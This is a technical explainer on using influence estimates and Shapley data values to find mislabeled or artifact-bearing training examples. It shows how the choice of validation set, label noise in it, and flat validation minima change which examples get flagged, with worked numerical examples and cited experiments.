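# Finding problematic training examples with influence estimates, and how the validation set shapes what is found

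## What an influence estimate is and how it is used to search training data

An influence estimate predicts how a machine-learning model's performance on some chosen examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians worked on the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to find which data points a linear model depended on. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to deep learning, and one of its main uses since then has been to find bad training data.

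A dataset of several hundred thousand examples is too large for anyone to read, and many of its labels may be unreliable. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that much training data comes from the web and is labeled by rules of thumb or non-expert crowdworkers, with no budget for quality control. Some labels are wrong, and others reflect the labeler's habits. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied data in which people pick the better of two chatbot answers, and may favor the longer or more flattering one regardless of quality. When they used influence estimates to flag 100 examples in a public dataset of such comparisons, human annotators judged 47 of them mislabeled. Even correctly labeled data can contain artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label but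 aren't part of the task. A reviewer has time to check perhaps a few hundred examples. Influence estimates give every training example a score, so the reviewer can rank the examples and start with those at the top.

### The calculation

Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its average loss is small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer on an example gets worse. Write θ for the parameters, z₁ to zₙ for the training examples and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training then looks for the θ that minimizes

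R(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

We call that minimum θ₀. The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a square table of how fast each entry of the gradient of the training loss R changes as each parameter changes, so it describes how sharply R curves around θ₀.

Now give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). The minimum moves a little, from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. At any minimum the gradient is zero, and this determines Δ. The gradient of R was zero at θ₀, and after a small move it is about HΔ. The extra term contributes about ε·g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀. These two have to cancel:

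HΔ + ε·g(z) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g(z).

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts one example's gradient into an estimate of how far that example moves the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points. In directions where the training loss is nearly flat, the parameters can move a long way without greatly increasing the loss on the other examples, so one example can shift them a lot.

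The last step brings in the validation set, the examples whose loss the reviewer cares about. Let v be the gradient of the average validation loss at θ₀. A parameter shift of Δ changes that loss by about v·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the

influence score of z = −v · H⁻¹g(z).

Deleting z from the training set amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so multiplying the score by −1/n predicts the effect of deletion, with no need to retrain the model.

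A positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the validation loss, so the example is harmful, and a negative score means it is helpful. Terms and signs vary between papers. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FASTIF*, call a harmful example "positively influential", Min and colleagues call it "negatively-contributing", and some methods reverse the sign. Below, positive always means harmful, whatever sign the original paper used.

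### Four numbers, one of them a typing error

Suppose someone estimates an average from four measurements, 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the 10 is a typing error. The model has one parameter, θ, and its loss on a measurement z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The training loss is smallest at the mean, θ₀ = 4. The gradient for each measurement there is θ₀ − z, and H is 1 because each gradient increases by the same amount as θ. The validation set is a single trusted value, 2. Its gradient is 4 − 2 = 2, so the influence score of z is −2 × (4 − z).

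| Measurement | Gradient at 4 | Influence score | Predicted change in validation loss if deleted | True change if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | +1 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | +12 | −3 | −2 |

The typing error gets the only positive score. The scores rank the four deletions correctly, from most beneficial to most damaging, but the predicted changes in loss are the wrong size. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will lower validation loss by 3. The loss actually falls by 2, from 2 to 0, because the mean of the remaining three numbers is 2.

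Two errors with opposite effects produce that gap. First, the formula predicts that deleting the 10 will move the estimate by −1.5, to 2.5, but the true move is −2. Deleting a measurement also removes its share of the curvature, so the curvature from the remaining three is lower than H. This error alone would make the prediction too small. Second, the formula treats the validation loss as a straight line with slope 2, but the real curve flattens as the estimate approaches 2. This makes the prediction too large, and it outweighs the first error. Both errors approach zero as the change in weight shrinks. With an extra weight of 0.01 on the typing error, the formula predicts a rise in validation loss of 0.12, and the true rise is 0.1206.

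Deleting one example out of 55,000 is a much smaller disturbance than deleting one out of four. Koh and Liang checked their predictions on images of handwritten digits by deleting individual examples and retraining. Predicted and actual changes matched closely for a simple linear classifier trained on 55,000 images. The correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training and that they trained on only a tenth of the training set to save time.

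### Self-influence

The scores in the table depend on the trusted validation value, and a value above 4 would reverse every sign. Koh and Liang also used a variant that needs no validation set. Self-influence is the estimated effect of a training example on its own loss, so its formula, −g(z) · H⁻¹g(z), uses the example's gradient twice. For the four measurements it comes to −9, −4, −1 and −36. The values are negative because extra weight on an example lowers its own loss. Examples are ranked by the size of these values, and the 10 again stands out, with −36.

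Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* why self-influence should find wrong labels. A mislabeled example is an outlier. The rest of the data pull the model toward a different answer, so the model predicts the recorded label only to the extent that it has learned from that one example. But self-influence measures how unusual an example is, and a rare but correct example is also unusual. Among the four numbers, the correct measurement 1 ranks second because it lies further from the mean than 2 or 3 does. A person therefore still has to check whether the examples with high self-influence are errors.

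### What changes in a large model

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian H is a p × p table of numbers. Building and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples. Guo and colleagues worked with a language model that had 14.7 million trainable parameters, which is small by current standards, but its full Hessian would have more than 200 trillion entries.

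The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. But developers usually stop training a neural network before that point, and in some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so H⁻¹ does not exist or is very unstable. The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H that has no negative curvature, and λ is a small positive number, called damping, added along the diagonal. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues (2022) showed that this modified formula estimates the effect of starting from the finished model and adjusting it to fit one example a little better or worse, with penalties for changing its predictions on the rest of the training data and for moving its parameters far. They call this the proximal Bregman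 response function, and it differs somewhat from the effect of retraining.

The validation gradient v is the same for all training examples, so a program can compute H⁻¹v once and then needs only one dot product per training example. The methods differ mainly in how they compute H⁻¹v or avoid needing it.

**Iterative estimates.** LiSSA, the algorithm Koh and Liang adopted, approximates the inverse of the Hessian by repeated multiplication, without building the Hessian itself. Dividing 1 by 0.5 this way means starting with 1, then repeatedly multiplying by (1 − 0.5) and adding 1, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on toward 2. LiSSA does this with vectors, estimating the curvature at each step from a small random sample of the training data and stopping after a limited number of steps. Convergence is slow in directions with little curvature (dividing by 0.01 takes about 300 steps to come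 within 5 percent), and accurate results often take thousands of steps. Guo and colleagues needed more than two hours to search about 390,000 training examples for the ones that most influenced a single prediction. They cut this to about a minute and a half, partly by scoring only the 1,000 training examples most similar to the one being predicted. This shortcut misses influential examples that do not look similar, and even a shortlist of 50,000 contained only about 60 percent of the most influential examples.

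TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, uses gradients from several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the validation example and weights the product by the step size. It then adds up the results. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on one example also lowers the loss on the other, so a positive sum in the original paper means the training example is helpful. TracIn doesn't use the Hessian, so it ignores curvature, and it also ignores whatever happened between checkpoints. An influence score estimates the effect of deleting an example, while TracIn estimates how much of the fall in loss over the whole of training came from steps that used it. This difference matters when a dataset contains two copies of a bad example. Deleting one may change almost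 nothing, in which case its influence score will be near zero, but TracIn attributes damage to both.

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of G that is an average over training examples, with a separate block for each layer of the network. Inverting an average of large matrices takes a lot of computation, but a short formula gives the inverse of each example's own matrix once damping is added. The method therefore averages these inverses instead. This gives a different result from inverting the average. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Min and colleagues combined DataInf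 with compression that shrinks each stored gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which makes it feasible to keep the gradients of an entire preference dataset.

**EK-FAC** approximates G by treating the network's layers as unrelated and assuming that, within each layer, the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients that flow back. Two small matrices can then replace one huge one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. A final correction refits the amount of curvature along each direction. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They counted only influence that passes through the multilayer perceptrons and held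 the attention layers fixed. Calculating gradients for all the candidate training texts still took too much compute, so for some searches they first selected 10,000 texts by word overlap with the query. They acknowledge that this filter significantly biases the results.

Each of these methods approximates a quantity that itself only approximates the effect of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists open problems that include errors that build up during training and differences between training runs caused only by the order of the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for large language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. It seems safest to treat a score as a reason to inspect an example, and the predicted change in loss as unproven until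 someone retrains the model.

### Shapley data values

A related score starts from a different hypothetical. The influence score concerns a small change to the actual training set. A Shapley data value averages over all the smaller training sets that the example might have joined. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took the definition from game theory, where it divides a reward fairly among players who cooperated to earn it. Let U(S) be the performance on the validation set of a model trained on a subset S of the data, for instance its validation loss with the sign reversed. The value of example i is

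value(i) = C · Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / (number of subsets the same size as S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other n − 1 examples and C is a constant. The division gives each subset size the same total weight. In the four-number example, adding the 10 to the set {1, 2, 3} raises validation loss by 2, but adding it to the set {2} raises it by 8, and the Shapley value takes account of both. A low or negative value marks a harmful example, which is the reverse of the sign for influence scores.

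Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from the constant, only this formula meets three conditions. First, an example that never changes performance has zero value. Second, two examples that always contribute equally have equal values. Third, if the performance measure is a sum, the value is too, so an example's value for a validation set is the sum of its values for the individual validation examples. They also state that no data point has a universal value. For example, a patient's record may be valuable for predicting one outcome but have little value for another.

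Calculating Data Shapley values exactly is impractical because 1,000 examples have more subsets than anyone could ever train on. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the examples. For each ordering, they add examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, record the gain, and stop once further additions hardly matter. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the retraining by computing contributions step by step during a single run. This method needs the validation set before training begins, which *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) counts among the method's main limitations. Someone who discovers a model's fault after training and wants to trace it with new validation examples would have to train again.

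### Wrong labels and artifacts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labeling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it contradicts the premise, and neutral otherwise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers received an image caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), which was built by a similar procedure and has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The training set, about 393,000 pairs, covers only five of the genres, so researchers can test a model on genres it wasn't trained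 on.

The labels in SNLI are fairly good. According to *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020), at least three of five raters agreed on the label for 98 percent of the pairs that the dataset's makers re-checked. But the way workers wrote the hypotheses introduced a different kind of flaw. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock, and for contradiction, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, and enough workers used it that the word "not" came to predict the contradiction label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses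 alone, and it performed well. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts in NLI data written by language models.

If somebody had labeled the sentence about three people a contradiction, a reviewer who read the pair could see the mistake and fix it. The sentence about the money has the right label, so a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing to correct. Any damage comes from this pair together with thousands of others, which teach a model to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

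The influence formula also treats the two cases differently. A wrong label usually produces a large gradient, because the model has learned from the correct pairs to predict a different answer, and the mislabeled pair will tend to have high self-influence. A model that relies on the artifact has low loss on the pair with "not", so the pair's gradient is small and self-influence will tend to rank it near the bottom. Such a pair will register as harmful only if the validation set includes examples that break the pattern, such as the hypothesis "The woman is not alone", which follows from the same caption.

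## What the mathematics says about dependence on the validation set

The influence score, −v · H⁻¹g(z), depends on the validation set only through v, the gradient of the average validation loss. Replacing the validation set therefore doesn't change the estimate of how z moves the parameters, but it can change whether that movement is predicted to lower or raise the validation loss.

### An average over validation examples

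Suppose the validation set has m examples with gradients v₁ to vₘ. Because v is the mean of these gradients,

influence score of z = (1/m) · [s₁(z) + … + sₘ(z)], where sⱼ(z) = −vⱼ · H⁻¹g(z).

Each sⱼ(z) is the score z would get if example j were the whole validation set. If the set contains several kinds of example, z's overall score is a weighted average of its mean scores on each kind, where the weights are each kind's share of the set. Whoever puts the set together chooses those weights, often without meaning to. Shapley data values are also sensitive to the validation set. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that random noise in the validation inputs pulled the values toward zero.

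In the four-number example, the model's estimate was 4 and the trusted validation value was 2. If someone had wrongly recorded that value as 9, the validation gradient would be 4 − 9 = −5 instead of 2, so the score of a measurement z would be 5 × (4 − z).

| Measurement | Score if the validation value is 2 | Score if it is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | +15 |
| 2 | −4 | +10 |
| 3 | −2 | +5 |
| 10 | +12 | −30 |

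The typing error now looks like the only helpful measurement, and a reviewer who started at the top of the list would throw out the 1. The arithmetic is correct, since the 10 does pull the mean toward 9. More validation values give some protection. If a share f of them are wrongly recorded 9s and the rest are 2s, the average gradient is 2 − 7f, and the scores keep the right signs as long as f is below 2/7, or about 29 percent.

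Some validation examples count more than others. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, a linear classifier, with two classes, the gradient of a validation example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. An example with p = 0.99 gets a factor of 0.01, and one with p = 0.1 gets a factor of 0.9, which is 90 times as large. When the model does well on most of the set, the few examples it gets wrong can largely determine the scores. Those examples may be the most informative in the set or may be mislabeled.

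### A validation set that shares the artifact

A sentence pair in an NLI training set can have the right label and still help teach a model that "not" signals contradiction. In a hypothetical case, its average score is −0.2 on validation examples that fit this artifact and +0.6 on those that break it. The positive score is larger in magnitude because examples that fit the artifact have small gradients.

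If a share f of the validation set breaks the artifact, the pair's overall score is

−0.2 × (1 − f) + 0.6 × f = 0.8f − 0.2.

When breaking examples make up 10 percent of the validation set, the score is −0.12 and the pair looks helpful. At 40 percent, the score is +0.12 and the same pair looks harmful. The sign changes at 25 percent. More generally, if the pair scores −a on the other examples and +b on the breaking examples, the sign changes when the share of breaking examples is a/(a + b). This share is smaller when the model does very badly on the breaking examples.

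Researchers usually get a validation set by holding out a random part of the data they collected. The same workers wrote both parts with the same habits, so breaking examples are about as rare in the validation set as in the training set. If their share is below the threshold, the pair will get a negative score and won't be flagged as a source of the artifact, however accurate the calculation is. The score is correct, because removing the pair would raise the loss on that validation set.

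Adding more validation examples of the same kind does not correct a misleading average. Suppose every fitting example contributes −0.2 and every breaking example +0.6. If 10 percent of the examples are breaking, the average contribution is −0.12. A random validation set of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.024, so the average is already five standard errors below zero. Using 10,000 examples would only increase confidence in the same misleading result.

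Separating the two kinds of example helps. A reviewer who suspects a particular artifact can calculate one score on the examples that fit it and another on the examples that break it, which requires computing one extra H⁻¹v. A pair that scores −0.2 and +0.6 is then easy to spot. But the reviewer has to guess the artifact first, and find or write examples that break it.

### Wrong labels in the validation set

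With the usual loss function, random labeling errors don't fully cancel out, so they may be more dangerous relative to a shared artifact than one would expect.

Consider a classifier with two classes and logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. For one validation example, let p be the probability the model gives to the true label, and let t be the model's raw score in favor of that label, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the recorded label is right, the loss is −log p, and its slope as t increases is −(1 − p). If the recorded label is wrong, the loss is −log(1 − p), and the slope is +p. Now suppose random errors flip each validation label with probability r. The expected slope is

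(1 − r) × [−(1 − p)] + r × p = p − (1 − r).

The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is this slope times the gradient of t, which doesn't depend on the recorded label. The expected gradient therefore has the right direction when p is below 1 − r, is zero at p = 1 − r, and reverses when p is above 1 − r.

When r = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the slope is −0.05 with a clean label. With noisy labels, it averages 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.95 = +0.05, so the example's average contribution is the same size as it should be but has the opposite sign.

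| Probability the model gives to the true label | Slope with a clean label | Expected slope if 10% of labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

If one validation label in ten is wrong, a model minimizes its expected validation loss by giving the true label a probability of 0.9, so a model at 0.95 is overconfident by that standard. A good training example that would make the model more confident then counts as harmful, and a mislabeled one that would make it less confident counts as helpful.

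Label noise can reverse the sign of the total score, depending on the mix of validation examples. The noise adds r to every slope, which is a small change relative to the slope where the model is wrong and a large one where it is confidently right. Suppose p is 0.99 for 90 percent of the validation examples and 0.3 for the rest, and a training example raises t equally on all of them. The average slope is −0.079 with clean labels and +0.021 with a tenth of the labels flipped, so even the total score has the wrong sign.

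This error is systematic, so a larger validation set does not reduce it. Sampling error, which comes from which examples happen to be in the set, shrinks with the square root of the set's size, so four times as many examples cut it in half. Random label flips add to the sampling error, but a larger set reduces that part too. With a million validation examples and a tenth of the labels flipped, there would be almost no sampling error, but the systematic error would be undiminished.

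One remedy is to measure validation loss with a symmetric loss, meaning one whose sum over every possible label is the same whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error is symmetric, but logistic loss is not. With two classes, if the model gives the correct label probability p, the mean absolute error is 2 − 2p when the recorded label is right and 2p when it is wrong, so the sum is always 2. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that, under a symmetric loss, uniform random errors in the training labels do not change which model is best, provided the errors are not too frequent.

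Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, applied the same algebra to validation gradients. The method they studied learns a weight for each training example by multiplying its gradient by the average validation gradient, much as influence does but without the Hessian. If the validation loss is symmetric, the label noise shrinks the expected validation gradient without changing its direction, even when training uses logistic loss. For two classes the factor is 1 − 2r, so at r = 0.1 every expected score shrinks by 20 percent and the ranking stays the same.

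This remedy has a serious drawback for someone looking for artifacts, because it gives very little weight to the validation examples that could expose them. The slope of mean absolute error is −2p(1 − p), which is close to zero both when the model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. If a validation example breaks an artifact and the model gives the true label a probability of only 0.02, the slope is −0.98 under logistic loss but about −0.04 under mean absolute error.

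Correcting the logistic loss avoids this. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives a weighted combination of the losses on all possible labels that equals the clean loss on average. For two classes it is

[(1 − r) × loss on the recorded label − r × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2r).

At a flip rate of r = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the corrected slope is −0.175 when the label is right and +1.075 when it is wrong. Averaged over the flips, this gives −0.05, the same as the uncorrected slope for a right label. The correction requires knowing or estimating r, however, and its two values are further apart than the uncorrected −0.05 and +0.95, so averaging out the flips to the same precision takes about one and a half times as many examples.

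It is less clear how much the reversal matters in practice. Ghosh and Lan found that mean absolute error did significantly better than logistic loss under uniform noise, but logistic loss still performed fairly well. They think the extra term was small in their setup, where the validation gradient trained only a small network that sets the weights. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* that the effect of validation-set quality and bias on such reweighting methods is not yet fully understood.

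A noisy validation set that works for choosing between models may not work for estimating influence, because accuracy ignores confidence, and confidence causes the reversal in the logistic gradient. If errors flip labels at rate r, a model with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of r + (1 − 2r)a, so the better model still has the higher expected score. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) concludes that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models.

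### Choosing a whole subset

A validation set much smaller than the training set can be enough for scoring examples one at a time. Picking the best subset to train on is harder because there are so many possible subsets. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards Faithful Data Selection* that, in the worst case, picking the best subset requires a validation set far larger than the training set.

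In their setting, a selection method receives n training examples and m validation examples, all drawn independently from the same source. It keeps a fraction λ of the training examples, with λ below one third, and a learning algorithm trains on those. The label is always a fixed function of the input, so a perfect classifier exists. For every λ, every large enough n and every m, they construct a family of classification problems with the following property. Whatever the selection method and learning algorithm, at least one problem in the family leads to an expected error rate of at least

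(λγ²/264) × n/(n + m), where γ = 1/3 − λ.

One particular learning algorithm gets close to zero error on every problem in the family, both when it trains on all the data and when it trains on the best subset of the permitted size. So a good subset exists, but no method can reliably find it, even with unlimited computing time. The factor n/(n + m) is one half when the training and validation sets are the same size and one tenth when the validation set is nine times as large. It approaches zero only if the validation set grows faster than the training set.

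The proof uses a large network in which every junction joins three links. Each link is labeled with a string of bits, and the three labels at a junction sum to zero in binary arithmetic without carrying, so any two of them determine the third. Inane and colleagues divide the links into small groups and secretly make one link in each group active. Most examples include a random link and its label in the input, so a classifier can copy the answer. In a few "masked" examples, the classifier must give the label of an active link without seeing it in the input. These are so rare that most groups have none in either the training or the validation set, and for those groups the active link can't be identified from the data.

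A selection method therefore has to preserve what the data reveal about nearly all the labels. Because of the rule at the junctions, the labels of the roughly n links hold as much information as about n/3 independent labels. The kept examples can carry only λn labels, plus a little information in the choice of which examples to keep. Since λ is below one third, some information is lost, and the classifier gets a substantial share of the links wrong. Someone who knew the active links could keep just the examples needed to work out their labels, and these fit within the limit. A larger validation set would reveal more active links, so the construction makes masked examples rarer as m grows. Mistakes on them then count for less, which is why the factor n/(n + m) appears.

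The theorem has little direct bearing on finding bad data. Every label in the construction is correct, so a reviewer would find no errors. The validation set comes from the same source as the test data, so the difficulty comes from its size and not from bias. The hard problems are also extreme. At λ = 0.2 they have 2⁶⁰ classes, yet with equally large training and validation sets the guaranteed error is only about seven mistakes in a million. No choice of λ raises it above about 20 in a million. The theorem does show that a modest validation set is not guaranteed to be enough to find the best training subset.

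Inane and colleagues instead look for a subset that produces nearly the same model as the full dataset, which requires no validation set. This can save computing time, but it would not clean the data, because a subset that faithfully reproduced the full model would also reproduce any reliance on an artifact.

### Flat validation minima

Even with a well-chosen validation set, the influence formula can estimate the effect on validation loss badly, partly because it uses a linear approximation of that loss. Most work on better methods has focused on estimating how far the parameters move. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* that the linear approximation is the bigger problem when the training data contain many wrong labels. If the validation loss curves sharply around the model's parameters, the estimate will be poor even when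 the predicted movement is perfect. The approximation stays accurate over larger movements where the loss is flat.

They support this with a bound on the probability that a score has the wrong sign:

probability of a wrong sign ≤ exp(−2μ²/R²).

R is the highest validation loss within a small distance of the model's parameters, so it is low only where the loss is low and flat. μ is a lower limit on the average size of the scores, taken separately over truly harmful and truly helpful examples. The theorem assumes that both averages have the correct sign.

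The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee, so the experiments are better evidence for the method. In the proof, a score is the difference between two validation losses, neither of which exceeds R, so μ cannot exceed R and the bound cannot fall below e⁻², or about 14 percent. If a typical example changes the validation loss by 1 percent of R, the bound is 99.98 percent.

To reach a flat region, Ye and colleagues fine-tune the trained model on the validation set with sharpness-aware minimization, which is designed to lower the highest loss among nearby parameter values instead of the loss at a single point. But as the model fits the validation set better, v and the ordinary scores shrink toward zero. Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for a method that repeatedly reweights training examples using a small clean set. In very wide networks whose gradients separate the classes well,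 the weights of mislabeled examples fall to zero and stay there until the model fits the clean set. After that, approximation errors become larger than the signal, and mislabeled examples can regain weight.

Ye and colleagues therefore replace the linear term with a curvature term. Their score is g(z) · H_val⁻¹g(z), where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. Apart from its sign, it has the same form as self-influence, but it is computed on a model tuned on the validation set. The score is always positive, so its sign cannot separate harmful examples from helpful ones. A high value marks an example as suspicious, because training on its recorded label would strongly change a model that already fits the validation data.

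They tested the score on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes with real human labeling errors. The validation set was 10,000 images with clean labels. The results below are for the noisiest set of training labels. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabeled image above a random correctly labeled one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| DataInf | 0.555 |
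| TracIn | 0.657 |
| LiSSA | 0.658 |
| EK-FAC | 0.722 |
| GEX, which tunes 32 versions of the model on the validation set | 0.933 |
| New score, ordinary tuning on the validation set | 0.959 |
| New score, sharpness-aware tuning | 0.965 |

Flatness accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since the new score already reaches an AUC of 0.959 with ordinary tuning. The new score matters much more. The standard influence formula had an AUC of 0.415 at the flat minimum, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gap also comes from when the older methods were applied. LiSSA reached 0.790 and DataInf 0.814 with a checkpoint from partway through training, picked because it gave the best detection results.

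Flatness made a bigger difference when Ye and colleagues used the scores to propose corrected labels for CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The proposed labels were correct for 70.6 percent of images with sharpness-aware tuning and 58.1 percent with ordinary tuning.

The size of the validation set had little effect. Cutting it from 10,000 images to 1,000 lowered the AUC of the best method from 0.965 to 0.937, and that of LiSSA from 0.658 to 0.648. But the labels in these sets were clean, and the theorem defines true influence relative to whatever validation set the reviewer has chosen. If that set shares an artifact with the training data, tuning on it will tend to reinforce the artifact. The new score, like self-influence, will then tend to rank the training examples from which the model learns the artifact among the least suspicious.

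## Experiments with deliberately planted errors

Researchers test whether a ranking puts bad examples near the top by planting errors, so that they know which examples are bad. They flip the labels of a known share of the training examples, train a model on the result and rank all the examples. Then they count how many flipped examples appear in the first 5, 10 or 20 percent of the list. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, checking 100 examples at random will find about 10 of the wrong ones, while checking the top 100 in a perfect ranking will find them all. Even a perfect ranking can't do this when more labels are flipped than are checked. If 40 percent are flipped, the first 30 percent of the list can contain at most three quarters of them.

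### Random flips and training loss

Koh and Liang ran an early version of this test in 2017 with 4,147 training emails, each labeled as spam or not. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, ignoring word order. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, which needs no validation set, and compared this order with ranking by training loss and with random order. Across 40 repeats with different flips, they found the flipped labels fastest using self-influence.

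Training loss is the natural rival because it costs almost nothing to compute, and in logistic regression the two rankings have much in common. If the model gives an email's recorded label probability p, the loss is −log p, while the size of the self-influence is

(1 − p)² × (x · H⁻¹x),

where x lists the words in the email. Both grow as p falls. The second factor is larger for emails with unusual words, which can pull the model toward their own labels and so lower their own loss. Suppose one mislabeled email has p = 0.3 and a second factor of 50, and another has p = 0.1 and a second factor of 10. Training loss puts the second email first (2.3 against 1.2), but self-influence puts the first one well ahead (24.5 against 8.1).

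The gap between influence methods and training loss was small in a much wider comparison. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) studied models that add up the outputs of many decision trees and work well on tabular data. Using 22 datasets and four software packages, they flipped 40 percent of the training labels (or substituted random values where the target was a number) and inspected between 5 and 30 percent of the list. They used a tenth of the test examples as the validation set. The two best influence methods, one of them an adaptation of TracIn, ranked slightly above training loss on average, but all three found about the same number of flipped labels.

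Brophy and colleagues also deleted examples one at a time and retrained, which directly measures what an influence score estimates. Across their experiments, this more exact method often did only slightly better than random order. Removing a single example can change how the trees branch, and they think these changes hide the effects that matter for choosing a group of examples.

Several recent tests don't show how much influence adds, because they compare influence methods only with one another. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) compares six ways of calculating influence on text datasets with 20 percent of labels flipped. *f-INE* (2025) tests a method that allows for randomness in training. With 20 percent of labels wrong in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the method did about as well as TracIn and 3.83 percent better than ordinary influence functions. Zhu and Cangelosi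 argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than training loss, but they did not test the two against each other. They did show that self-influence can find unplanted errors. They judged 16 of the 20 images it ranked highest in the unaltered MNIST data to be mislabeled or ambiguous.

Ranking examples by loss can be a very strong way to find label errors when the model has not trained on the examples it scores. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned language models and ranked held-out examples by loss, which significantly outperformed more complex detectors from earlier work. Holding examples out matters because a large model can memorize a wrong label it trains on, which lowers its loss on that example.

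### Scoring each class separately

Averaging over the validation set can hide a wrong label. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a mislabeled example usually strongly harms examples of its true class, while its effects on other classes are small and erratic. For example, a mislabeled NLI pair might have harm scores of +0.9 on validation examples from its true class and −0.5 and −0.3 on the other two, so that it looks almost harmless with an average of only +0.03.

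Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with the gradients of the network's last layer. The dot product of two examples' gradients in that layer is the product of two factors. One compares the model's internal representations of the examples, and the other compares the errors in its predicted probabilities. If the model is equally confident about both examples and spreads the remaining probability evenly, the second factor is C − 1 times as large for two examples of the same class as for two of different classes, where C is the number of classes. It is therefore twice as large with the three NLI labels, but no larger with two classes. Any gain in the two-class case has to come from the first factor, whose sign is also less reliable across classes.

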